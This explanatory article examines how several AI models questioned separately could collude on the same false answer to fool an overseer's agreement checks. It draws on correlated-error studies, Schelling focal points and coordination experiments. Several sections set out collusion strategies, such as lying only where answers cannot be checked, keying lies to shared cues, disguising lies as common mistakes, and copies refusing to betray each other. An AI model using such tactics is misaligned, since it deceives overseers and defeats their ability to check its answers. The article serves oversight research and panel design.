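# Collusion among untrusted AI models to present agreed false answers

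## What does agreement between AI models show, and when does it show nothing?

An agreement check treats an answer as more likely to be true because several AI models gave it separately. The reasoning is much older than AI. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, gives the example of a company that sends three engineers to assess a bridge and trusts their verdict if they all agree. Language models now answer questions in medicine, science and mathematics that most readers cannot check, and some that are impractical for anyone to check. The overseer, meaning the person or system that reads the answers and decides what to believe, can still see whether two models gave the same answer.

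Agreement between AI models is good evidence that an answer is true only if the models were unlikely to give the same false answer. They may do so because they share a mistake, or because they are deceptive and prefer the same falsehood. Researchers have measured shared mistakes many times. Deceptive agreement is harder to measure because a deceptive model has a reason to behave well during testing.

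### Where overseers rely on agreement

Companies and researchers routinely have one language model grade the output of another, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. Because a single judge has quirks, they often use a panel of judges and take the majority verdict. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) describes such panels as common in business evaluation pipelines, which use agreement among the judges as a proxy for correctness.

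Majority voting applies the same idea to the answers themselves. An overseer can put a question to one model many times and keep the most common answer, or put it once to each of several models. Agreement checks worked very well when *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested the second method with four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, all four gave the same answer to 85% of the problems, and 99.5% of those shared answers were correct. On two years of the AIME, a harder American contest, every unanimous answer was correct.

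Agreement can also serve as a training signal when there is no answer key. Liu fine-tuned two small models on answers that their peers agreed on and recovered most of the gain that true labels gave. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a related method, in which an algorithm searches for labels that are logically consistent and that a model can predict from one another. A version of the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant trained this way, without human labels, performed about as well as its human-supervised counterpart. But training can fail when models learn from their own majority votes. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), performance rose at first and then fell rapidly, while the accuracy of the voted labels kept declining. Hiding the wrong labels from the model prevented the collapse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) explains that such training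 amplifies whatever the model already prefers, which helps only while the preference is right. A wrong agreed answer can therefore do more harm in training than when it misleads a reader once, because the model learns from it.

All three uses assume that models err independently. This assumption goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved in 1785 that if voters are each better than chance and err independently, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as voters are added. Independence here means that once the true answer is fixed, learning that one model got the question wrong, and how, gives no information about whether or how another will.

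### Two models at 80%

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions. Both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and they pick the same wrong option in a third of those cases, or 1.3% of all questions. So they agree on 65.3% of the questions, and an agreed answer is right about 98% of the time (64 / 65.3). The overseer is left with about a third of the questions undecided. With a third model of the same kind, unanimous answers would be right 99.8% of the time.

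Now suppose that when both models are wrong, they pick the same option 60% of the time rather than 33%. The 60% is a measured figure, with its source given below. The two models then share a wrong answer on 2.4% of the questions, and an agreed answer is right about 96% of the time. Agreement is therefore slightly less reliable for the overseer than it was at 33%.

An *untrusted model* is a capable model whose overseer cannot rule out that it will deceive on purpose, even if no one has caught it lying. A *trusted model* is one, usually weaker, that its overseer has good reason to think will not deceive on purpose. Models make a *shared error* when they give the same wrong answer because they all believe it or are all biased towards it. *Collusion* is two or more models acting together towards a goal their overseer does not share, and in an agreement check it takes the form of giving the same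 false answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying human-like intent. Models can collude without communicating, because they may still converge on an option that stands out, known as a focal point.

Suppose the two models deliberately give the same false answer on 5% of the questions, and these lies are among the 20% that each model gets wrong, so each still scores 80%. On the other 95% of questions, each is right 84.2% of the time, and their honest errors match at the same 60% rate as before. The results for the three cases, per thousand questions, are as follows.

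| Case | Both right | Same honest mistake | Same lie | Agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, spread evenly | 640 | 13 | 0 | 98% |
| Wrong answers match 60% of the time | 640 | 24 | 0 | 96% |
| The same, with collusion on 5% of questions | 674 | 14 | 50 | 91% |

(If the lies come on top of the ordinary errors, so that each model's score drops to 76%, the last figure is 89%.)

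The drop to 91% comes entirely from the fifty questions the models chose to lie about, where an agreed answer is never right. On the other 950, which they answer honestly, an agreed answer is still right 98% of the time. An overseer could not detect this from the numbers they would normally watch. Each model's score stays at 80%, and the rate of agreement rises from 66% to 74%, which most people would take for good news. If the models lie only where nobody can check, which is where a lie is most likely to succeed, a trial on questions with known answers will still find that 98% of agreed answers are right. The overseer may also care more about the fifty questions than about the other 950 together, for example if they concern whether a piece of code contains a back door or whether a new model is safe to release.

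Adding models repairs the second case in the table and leaves the third as it was. Liu gives a formula for the rate at which a panel of *M* models is unanimous and wrong:

Floor = s^M × E[(1 − p)^M]

Here *p* is the chance that a model answers a given question correctly, which varies from question to question; *E* is the average over questions; and *s* is the chance that a model that errs gives the wrong answer that other erring models tend to give. For honest models, both factors shrink as the panel grows, though slowly if the questions are hard for all of them. When all the models have agreed on a lie, each is certain to be wrong and to give the agreed answer, so both factors equal one for a panel of any size.

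*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) relates the reliability of agreement to how wrong votes are distributed. Models can agree strongly on a wrong answer only if their wrong votes concentrate on it. If wrong votes always divide evenly between two answers, any answer with more than half the votes must be right, and if they divide evenly among three, more than a third is enough. If they all fall on one answer, no share of the vote guarantees correctness. In the paper's data, on questions where the most common answer was wrong, the effective number of competing wrong answers had a median between 1.33 and 1.50, so even honest models' wrong votes were concentrated on few answers. Models that collude on a single false answer all vote for it by design, which makes the effective number 1.

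### How alike the errors of real models are

The 60% in the example comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 350 models, mostly using data from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, 71 models had each answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options per question. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For every pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched. The average was 60% on Helm, where picking wrong answers at random would give 33%, and 42% on Hugging Face, where it would give 13%. Nearly every pair matched more often than chance would predict. One pair on Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed,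 although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

Models from the same company, with the same base architecture or of similar size resembled each other more. So did accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for those factors. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain are more often the same ones, so agreement may not become more informative as models improve. Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers as the answer key to grade other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because shared errors were marked as correct.

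Two unrelated models may choose the same wrong answer more often than random picking would predict, because many questions have one tempting wrong option. Tieman and Markou (2026) correct for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they estimated how strongly each question's wrong options attracted the other 36, and counted only the matches beyond what that attraction predicted. On average, some excess matching remained, and it was larger for pairs that build their text in similar ways. They measured this similarity by compressing the two models' replies to open-ended prompts together to see how much structure the replies shared. The least similar pairs showed about half the excess of the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167, on a scale where zero is chance). Differences in the meaning of the replies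 predicted almost none of the excess. These findings can help an overseer choose a panel of models. The correction makes little difference to an overseer reading two matching answers, because a shared wrong answer is just as misleading when the option was a tempting one.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It has the form

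κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns to the options: for each question one multiplies the two models' probabilities option by option, adds up the products, and then averages over questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models of the same quality would reach. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models place on the correct option, and every question has *n* options, then

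c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

A CAPA value of zero means that the models agree no more often than independent models with the same accuracy would, and a value of one means that they always agree. Unlike older measures of error overlap, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

In the worked example, if each model puts all its probability on the answer it gives, CAPA is 0.03 when wrong answers match 60% of the time and 0.24 once the models collude on 5% of questions. CAPA measures whether two models agree more than expected, whatever the reason, so this increase can't establish collusion. Two honest models that are each 80% accurate would also score 0.24 if they were both wrong on 8.6% of the questions instead of 4% and gave matching answers on 60% of those.

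Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judge models marked free-text answers by 39 other models as right or wrong, without an answer key, on 8,707 questions from a difficult benchmark. Judges accepted more answers from models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges, but with accuracy held fixed the correlation stayed between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. A large Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. The researchers then compared 130 models across levels of ability and found, as Kim and colleagues had, that more capable models make more similar errors. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.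 The researchers could not show that similarity causes the favouritism, because nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar without also making it worse.

Several studies from 2026 convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items, taking the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. If errors correlate on average at φ, then *k* judges are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time instead of the predicted 99.99%, and no more sophisticated weighting of the votes closed more than 11% of the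 panel's shortfall in accuracy. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but other tasks give similar results. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 votes, with errors correlating at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between models making rough numerical estimates. For forecasts of future events, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

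The worked example therefore overstated how reliable agreement between honest models is. It allowed their wrong answers to match, but assumed that one model was no more likely to err on a question when the other did. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, both models would be wrong on about 10% of the questions. If 60% of those answers matched, an agreed answer would be right 92% of the time with honest models, compared with 91% under collusion. Even an overseer who knew the true reliability of agreed answers could not infer from it whether the models were honest.

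The reliability of agreement also varies widely by subject. The four-model panel that did so well on competition mathematics was right in only 77% of its unanimous answers on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions. Among the unanimous mistakes, Liu found conventions that every model had misapplied, such as reporting a quantity in the textbook default unit. On a test of Colombian law, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote among 15 models reached 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found errors in 13% to 22% of unanimous answers on three medical question sets and in 79% of them on a fourth, written at expert level. However, its panels appear to have run on one underlying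 model at a time, which would make agreement easier to reach.

### A shared error and an agreed lie

Agreement from a shared error looks identical to agreement from collusion. Gradient Institute writes of groups of similar models that "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration", and a group that lies together also appears to corroborate its answer. The two kinds of agreement have different causes, and their other differences follow from that.

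*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* lists three likely sources of the errors that models share: knowledge learned from similar text, the way the questions are posed, and mistakes in the answer key. Its audit of the key flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible mistakes. Removing these changed the models' common error by only about 5%, which leaves the first two sources to explain most of it. Models can agree on a lie without any of these sources. They may know the right answer but share a preference that the overseer believe something else, along with some way of arriving at the same falsehood.

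Shared errors and collusion tend to affect different questions. Models make the same errors mostly on questions that are hard or have a plausible wrong answer, whether or not anyone can check, so an overseer can estimate the rate of shared errors from a sample. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) does this with panels of three models that accept or reject factual claims. It first gives the panel claims known to be false and counts how often all three models accept one. This happened 3 times as often as independent errors would predict when the claims contained altered numbers, and 18 times as often when they contained altered names. If the excess is large, the overseer stops relying on that panel's agreement and has the claims it accepts checked against a source. The method works only if the panel treats test claims and real claims alike. Even with honest models, the estimate becomes outdated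 when the claims change, so Zhou and Lin recommend repeating it periodically. Colluding models choose which questions to lie about based on what they would gain and how likely the overseer is to find out, so they are least likely to reveal themselves on a sample of questions the overseer can check.

Giving models reliable information removes many shared errors. When Zhou and Lin gave the same three judges a trusted reference text with each claim, the judges no longer unanimously accepted any false claims. That was a best case, because the researchers knew the references were sound. In *Unanimously Wrong*, researchers showed retrieved counter-evidence to panels that had already agreed. This broke 14% to 27% of wrong agreements but only 3% to 6% of right ones. Telling the models to play devil's advocate without giving them evidence changed none of 746 agreed answers, so the changes came from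 the evidence. The lower correlations across model families suggest that a more varied panel also helps.

None of these remedies reliably prevents lying. A reference text doesn't help if a model already knows the truth, and an overseer with a reliable reference for every question hardly needs the panel. Varied training doesn't help if the models share a reason to deceive. Changing the incentives so that the models don't gain from lying could help. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay adapted from a report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examines which conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for a selfish superintelligent system, and argues that collusion among question-answering systems "can readily be avoided". An overseer might also make it harder for the models to settle on the same falsehood, or try to detect deception in their internal activations. All three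 approaches have to work on questions for which the overseer has no answer key.

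## How can models that cannot communicate settle on the same falsehood?

Two untrusted models that cannot communicate and are questioned separately by an overseer can collude only if they both choose to lie about the same question and tell the same lie.

### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling considers a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed on a meeting place. Each wants to go where the other will go, so they need a place that is obvious to both and that each expects the other to find obvious. Such an option is called a focal point.

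Game theorists call this kind of problem a pure coordination game, in which players choose separately and win only if their choices match. Every matching set of choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own choice. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) gives the example of two players who must name the same number between 1 and 100. Of the 10,000 possible pairs of answers, 100 match, so random choice would succeed 1% of the time. The rules favour no matching pair over another, but people do better than chance because they tend to choose 1, 50 or 100.

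Schelling tried similar puzzles on an informal sample. When asked to match a partner on heads or tails, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails, so two of them drawn at random would match about 75% of the time. In another puzzle, 41 people tried to tick the same one of sixteen squares, and 24 ticked the one in the upper left corner. Most of those asked to meet a stranger somewhere in New York chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon as the time.

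A focal point need not be anyone's favourite. People who pick any positive number tend to say 3, 7, 13, 100 or 1. When they try to pick the number that others will pick, they most often choose 1, because there are too many favourites to choose between but only one smallest number. Schelling also used a map with one house and many crossroads. The eleven people who headed for the house all met, while the four who headed for a crossroads went to four different ones. According to Aharon and colleagues, players who find different things striking may have no common focal point, but they can still converge if exactly one option stands apart from the rest in a way they all recognise.

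### Which lie to tell

Suppose two models have both decided to lie, and each independently chooses false answer *i* with probability pᵢ. The probability that they tell the same lie is Σ pᵢ². For *n* models, it is Σ pᵢⁿ. The table gives the result for four kinds of question.

| Question | Two models | Three models | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, so only one lie is possible | 100% | 100% | 100% |
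| Three false options, equally likely | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| Three false options, chosen with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 66% | 51% | 33% |
| Open question, where 40% choose one answer and the rest scatter | 16% | 6% | 1% |

The 40% in the last row is roughly the share of Schelling's respondents who chose 1 when they could name any positive number.

On a yes/no question, such as whether a piece of code contains a back door, models that have decided to lie will all give the same false answer. An overseer who asks which line contains the back door, or what it does, gives liars more ways to contradict each other. But adding possible false answers helps only if the liars choose different ones. As the panel of models grows, the most popular lie accounts for more of the chance that all the liars match, so that chance depends mainly on how strongly one false answer stands out.

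Whether the models succeed also depends on how the overseer counts votes. Suppose three models each choose independently among the same three lies, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. All three tell the same lie 51% of the time, but at least two do so 95% of the time. An overseer who accepts a majority answer therefore loses most of the protection that comes from having several possible lies.

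Colluding models can use the mistakes that honest models already share as focal points. Each could choose the error that a competent but careless reasoner would make, or a false belief that most experts in the field hold. If the overseer finds the lie, it looks like an honest mistake. However, some questions have no single tempting mistake, and where one exists, the overseer may also think of it and check for it. The danger is greatest when the models can easily identify the mistake but the overseer cannot.

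### When to lie

Models that always choose the same lie will still contradict each other if they lie at different times. Suppose each of two models knows the right answer, lies with probability *r*, and decides independently of the other. Both lie with probability *r*², and exactly one lies with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*).

When *r* is 0.1, the models lie together on 1% of questions and contradict each other on 18%. When *r* is 0.5, they lie together on 25% and contradict each other on 50%. Contradictions become rarer at higher rates, falling to 18% when *r* is 0.9, but models that lie about nearly everything would fail any test with known answers. Occasional lying at random is a poor strategy for colluders, since at a rate of 0.1 it produces eighteen contradictions for every joint lie.

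The two models do much better if they can both recognize a cue in the question for when to lie. Schelling describes the same problem for a mob, whose members are safe only if they all act at once. Even if the authorities arrest the mob's leader, a dramatic incident can serve as the signal to act, because everyone sees it and knows that the others have seen it. For models, the cue might be the topic of the question, or a sign that nobody will be able to check the answer.

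Suppose that 5% of questions carry such a cue, and that each model lies on 90% of those and on no others. The models then lie together on about 4% of all questions and contradict each other on 0.9%. Without a cue, models that lied just as often would lie together on 0.2% and contradict each other on 8.6%. An overseer can remove some cues, for example by making test questions look like real ones, but can't remove a question's topic.

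When one model lies and the other doesn't, the overseer sees only that they disagree. Honest models often disagree too, as the two 80% accurate models in the earlier example did on about a third of the questions. One-sided lies therefore put colluders at risk only if the overseer investigates disagreements and can sometimes find out which model was wrong.

### Truth as a focal point

The truth might be the strongest focal point of all, because two models that know it already have an answer in common. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, based his *SchellingCoin* proposal on this idea (Buterin, 2014). He wanted programs on a blockchain to be able to learn facts about the outside world, such as an exchange rate or the temperature in Berlin, without relying on a single source. Participants would submit sealed answers and then reveal them, and those in the middle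 half of the range would receive a reward. Since nobody checks the answers, each participant only has to be close to the others. Buterin argued that they would tell the truth because they would expect everyone else to do so. He compared the scheme to police questioning suspects in separate rooms, where honest suspects give matching accounts without effort but liars find it nearly impossible to hit on the same story.

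Police who question two suspects separately ask each for a story, and a story has many details. If two liars have a 66% chance of matching on each detail, independently of the others, they match on all of five details only 13% of the time. Models that lie on a yes/no question have no such details to match. An overseer can get more details to compare by asking each model for its reasons as well as its verdict. This helps less if the lie starts from a natural mistake, because the other details then follow from it. For example, two models that pretend to misread the same term in a problem can do the rest of the calculation correctly and reach the same wrong figure by the same steps.

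Buterin's participants also have no reason to prefer a falsehood, and deceptive models may have one. For them, telling the truth is the safe alternative to lying. Suppose that a model gains *g* from a lie that its partner repeats and loses *c* from a lie that its partner contradicts, and that telling the truth brings neither gain nor loss. If *q* is the probability that the partner tells the same lie, lying pays on average only when qg > (1 − q)c, or

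q > c / (g + c)

If a model loses nine times as much from a failed lie as it gains from a successful one, it must be more than 90% sure that its partner will tell the same lie. In the example with three false options, the most popular lie has only an 80% chance of matching, even if the partner is certain to lie, so the truth is the better choice. If the loss only equals the gain, the model must be more than 50% sure, and the most popular lie is the better choice as long as the partner lies more than 62.5% of the time. Liars therefore start at a disadvantage, but it is large only if the overseer penalizes failed lies heavily or the models are unsure of each other.

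The disadvantage can disappear if the overseer rewards agreement itself. Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, compares two votes. In one, the truth is B, and most voters honestly say so, while 20% are attackers or have taken bribes. In the other, the truth is A, but 80% are attackers or have taken bribes to say B. The results look the same, so a rule that pays the majority also pays the liars in the second vote. A voter who expects a false majority earns more by joining it. Buterin proposed letting participants bet against a result, which works only if people outside the vote can eventually recognise the right answer.

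Economists' payment schemes for encouraging honesty have a similar weakness. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that telling the truth is one equilibrium of such schemes, but typically not the one that pays the most. The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which paid participants soon switched to untruthful answers that earned more.

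Numerical questions allow another kind of lie, which Buterin called micro-cheating. Participants who would all profit from a higher price could each report slightly more than the true one and still fall in the middle half of the answers. They only need to lie in the same direction, without agreeing on a figure. An overseer who counts two estimates as agreeing when they are within a few per cent of each other faces the same problem. Buterin suggested defining the quantity so exactly that honest answers would be identical, or rounding it so coarsely that small shifts would make no difference.

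### Why copies have an easier task

Buterin's scheme relied on many separate participants. Anyone who controlled more than half the votes could set the result, and he thought that a group with 49% could probably break the scheme too, while one with 1% could not. An overseer who puts a question to five copies of one model may in effect be giving all five votes to a single participant.

Copies of the same model also match more often, on average, than different models do. The sum of squares gives the chance of a match between models that choose each false answer with the same probability. If a second model chooses false answer *i* with a different probability qᵢ, the chance of a match is Σ pᵢqᵢ. Suppose one model chooses among three lies with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Each would match a copy of itself 66% of the time, but they would match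 each other only 17% of the time. In general, two different models can't match each other more often than the average of their rates with their own copies, because Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² is never negative. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family match more often than mixed groups.

Copies can also skip much of the reasoning that Schelling describes, in which players have to guess what their partner expects them to expect. A model that can identify its partner as a copy with the same question can use its own answer to predict the partner's, because the copy will probably follow the same line of thought. The answer doesn't have to stand out to anyone else. A commenter on *Self-Coordinated Deception in Current AI Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that copies may match through arbitrary associations that another model wouldn't share.

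Copies sometimes give different answers because developers usually have models choose their words partly at random. A copy can compensate by working out which answer it would give most often and always choosing it. If both copies in the example did this without error, their matching rate would rise from 66% to 100%. The same method helps them decide when to lie, because two copies that weigh a question in the same way tend to reach the same decision. On any given question, *r* is then close to zero or one, and one copy rarely lies alone.

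### Whether the models would betray each other

Models that can collude may still have reasons not to. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that an overseer can avoid collusion among question-answering systems. He says collusion is easier when the systems are few and similar, communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly, and can see what the others did, and when the plan survives if some of them defect. An overseer can reverse these conditions by using many systems with different training and opposed aims, limiting what passes between them, having each answer once with no memory of earlier rounds, and setting up the check so that one honest answer exposes the lie. Drexler adds that developers have other reasons to build systems this way, since varied proposals and independent critics also improve answers. His argument also applies to very capable systems,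 which would understand that the others differ from them and correctly conclude that trying to collude was risky.

Critics reply that if twenty systems far more intelligent than their overseer could all gain by cooperating, they would probably find a way that the overseer had not foreseen. For example, each might estimate how likely systems like the others are to cooperate, and join in if that likelihood is high enough. Drexler answers that this describes some possible groups of systems, whereas he claims only that there are other groups in which collusion fails. An example of successful collusion does not refute that claim. But an overseer needs to know whether collusion would fail in a particular panel, and can't tell this from a list of favourable conditions without knowing how much of each is enough.

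Conflicting aims may not stop models from settling on the same falsehood. In another of Schelling's games, two players received $3 and $2 if both chose heads, and $2 and $3 if both chose tails. The second player did better on tails, yet 15 of the 22 people in that role chose heads, as did 16 of the 22 in the first. Players paired at random would have matched about 58% of the time, compared with 75% when their interests did not conflict. The conflict made matching harder but did not prevent it, because both players still gained more from any match than from none. Models that want different falsehoods could likewise settle on one that suits some of them better than others, if they all prefer it to the truth.

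*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) supports Drexler's position with a formal result. It covers a user who consults several models whose aims differ from the user's and from each other's. If some weighted mixture of the models' aims comes close to the user's own, competition among the models can serve the user about as well as a fully aligned model would. For example, one adviser who exaggerates a risk and another who plays it down can be more useful together than either is alone. The condition becomes easier to meet as the user adds more varied models. It fails if all the models' aims differ from the user's in the same direction, and adding copies of one model doesn't help, because they bring no new aims. The result applies to models that compete, so it doesn't show that they would still compete when they could gain more by colluding.

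The case against relying on betrayal is strongest for copies of the same model. Suppose two copies have told the same lie, and the overseer offers each a reward for exposing it. If both stay silent, each gains 3. If only one confesses, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. If both confess, each gets 1. Causal decision theory assumes that one copy's choice cannot affect the other's, so it favors confessing whatever the other does. Evidential decision theory instead treats one's own choice as evidence of what the other copy will choose. If the other copy makes the same choice with probability *q*, silence has an expected value of 3*q* and confession has an expected value of *q* + 5(1 − *q*), so silence is better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Raising the reward for a lone confession from 5 to 38 would raise this threshold to 95%. For perfect copies, no reward for a lone confession is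 large enough, because neither copy expects to be the only one to confess. The overseer would have to give each copy more than 3 even when both confess.

A model's behaviour therefore depends heavily on which of these theories it follows, and critics of Drexler doubt that developers know how to train a model to treat its copy as a stranger. Copies might also want different things. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects many misaligned models either to care specifically about their own fate or to be unsure what they would value on reflection. A model that cares about its own fate gains nothing directly from its copy's success, although under evidential reasoning it may still stay silent for its own sake. One reader of Redwood's blog objected that a model can be unsure of its values and still expect other misaligned models to arrive at the same ones.

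Drexler accepts that, for some purposes, an overseer should count copies of a model as a single source of information, however many of them agree. But copies without a shared clock can't time their actions together, and if they can't exchange messages, they can't coordinate on anything that only one of them has learned. An overseer can also ask a copy many versions of a question, restarting it from a saved state each time so that it doesn't remember earlier attempts. A lying copy then has to keep its answers consistent across versions it can't compare.

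## How well do current models match answers without communicating?

Two models that lie without communicating are more likely to match if one false answer stands out strongly to both. Researchers have measured how often language models choose the same option, and which changes to a question make them match less often. Most of these experiments used harmless questions and told the models to match.

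### Choosing from a list

Aharon and colleagues gave language models a set of coordination questions that economists had earlier tried on about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had its own 14 questions, each with a few options, such as five times of the week. Players were told to "pick" any option, "guess" a partner's choice, or "coordinate" with a partner, in which case both earned points if their choices matched and nothing if they didn't.

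The main analysis covers seven models whose weights anyone can download: three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. The researchers ran each question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orderings of the options. They calculated a coordination index, which is the chance that two answers drawn at random are the same. The normalised index multiplies this by the number of options. A score of 1 is about what random choice would give, and on a question with five options a score of 5 means every answer was the same. The table gives the average normalised index for humans and for two of the model families.

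| Questions and instruction | Humans | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Humans gave varied answers when they were free to pick and more similar ones when they had a reason to match, gaining 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. The models already gave similar answers when picking, and the instruction to coordinate added only 0.15 to 0.29. When the researchers pooled all seven models, they still did about as well as humans in Amsterdam, but humans clearly beat them on the "guess" and "coordinate" tasks in Nottingham. Models from the same family still did better than mixed groups on every task.

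The models trailed humans most where the obvious choice depends on everyday life. When asked to match on a time of the week, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two options. When asked to match on a prize, people chose money and would have matched 87% of the time. The models leaned towards chocolate and matched 54% of the time, slightly less than when they were picking without trying to match. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime among them.

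A short hint could change these results a great deal. When the prompt told the models to answer as someone from Nottingham would, they nearly always chose Saturday night and matched about 95% of the time. When it told them to choose the option least like the others, they switched to "win nothing" on the prize question. A model's choice depends on how the prompt frames the task, and an overseer controls much of that framing.

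Models and people also differ in which options stand out to them. When GPT-oss-120B's answers were mixed with human ones under the plain "coordinate" instruction, the index was 0.54 lower than for humans alone on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 lower on the Nottingham ones. An overseer who tries to predict a lie by considering which falsehood they would choose may therefore check the wrong one.

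The GPT-oss models have low, medium and high reasoning settings, but the higher settings did not reliably improve scores and sometimes lowered them. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then chose whichever option came first in the list. With the Nottingham hint and high reasoning, it often chose 1978 from the list of years because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year.

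Taking the first option failed because the researchers had shuffled the list. If three orderings each put a different option first, a model that always takes the first one matches itself only about a third of the time, whereas it would always match if every copy saw the same ordering. An overseer who sends two models an identical multiple-choice question therefore gives them a focal point, the first wrong option on the list. Shuffling the options separately for each model removes this focal point and has almost no downside, since a model that honestly reports the right answer can find it in any position.

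Aharon and colleagues also tested a game in which the players' interests conflict. Two players separately decide which of them should get each disc on a board. If they agree, that player receives the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. GPT-oss-120B, paired with recorded human choices, played much like a simple rule that gives each disc to the nearer player. A language model and a human together earned about 61 points, compared with 51 for two humans. As in Schelling's game with unequal prizes, the players could match despite their conflicting interests.

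### Open questions and an invented excuse

Models match answers most easily when there are few options. *Schelling Coordination in LLMs*, a literature review, reports that GPT-4 matched almost perfectly on heads or tails, and that models asked to choose the same whole number agreed about half the time.

*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an experiment posted on LessWrong, gave five reasoning models from different developers 75 short prompts, such as "an island", with no list of options. The models were GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model scored a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. GPT-5 did best, averaging 1.84 out of a possible 4 points per prompt. On average, a pair of models matched on about 43% of the prompts, well above the 16% in the earlier example of an open question.

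All five models answered 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and "pond" when asked for "a minor lake". They did not all name the same island or the same AI model, and Grok answered "Grok" for the latter. The scoring ignored capitalization and punctuation but otherwise required identical wording. An overseer who compared the meanings of answers would find more matches.

The 2025 post *Self-Coordinated Deception in Current AI Models* tested whether models' answers match when they lie. The prompt cast the model as a student who had played video games instead of doing homework, and asked for a good excuse in no more than two sentences. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 each answered 100 times in separate conversations. Each then answered another 100 times with a longer prompt that said other instances would receive the same request and told the model to use focal points to find the most common answer.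 GPT-4o sorted the excuses into types.

With the longer prompt, the share of the most common type of excuse rose from 39% to 75% for GPT-4o and from 66% to 91% for o3. Two instances of o3 would both have given the most common type about 44% of the time with the short prompt and 83% with the long one.

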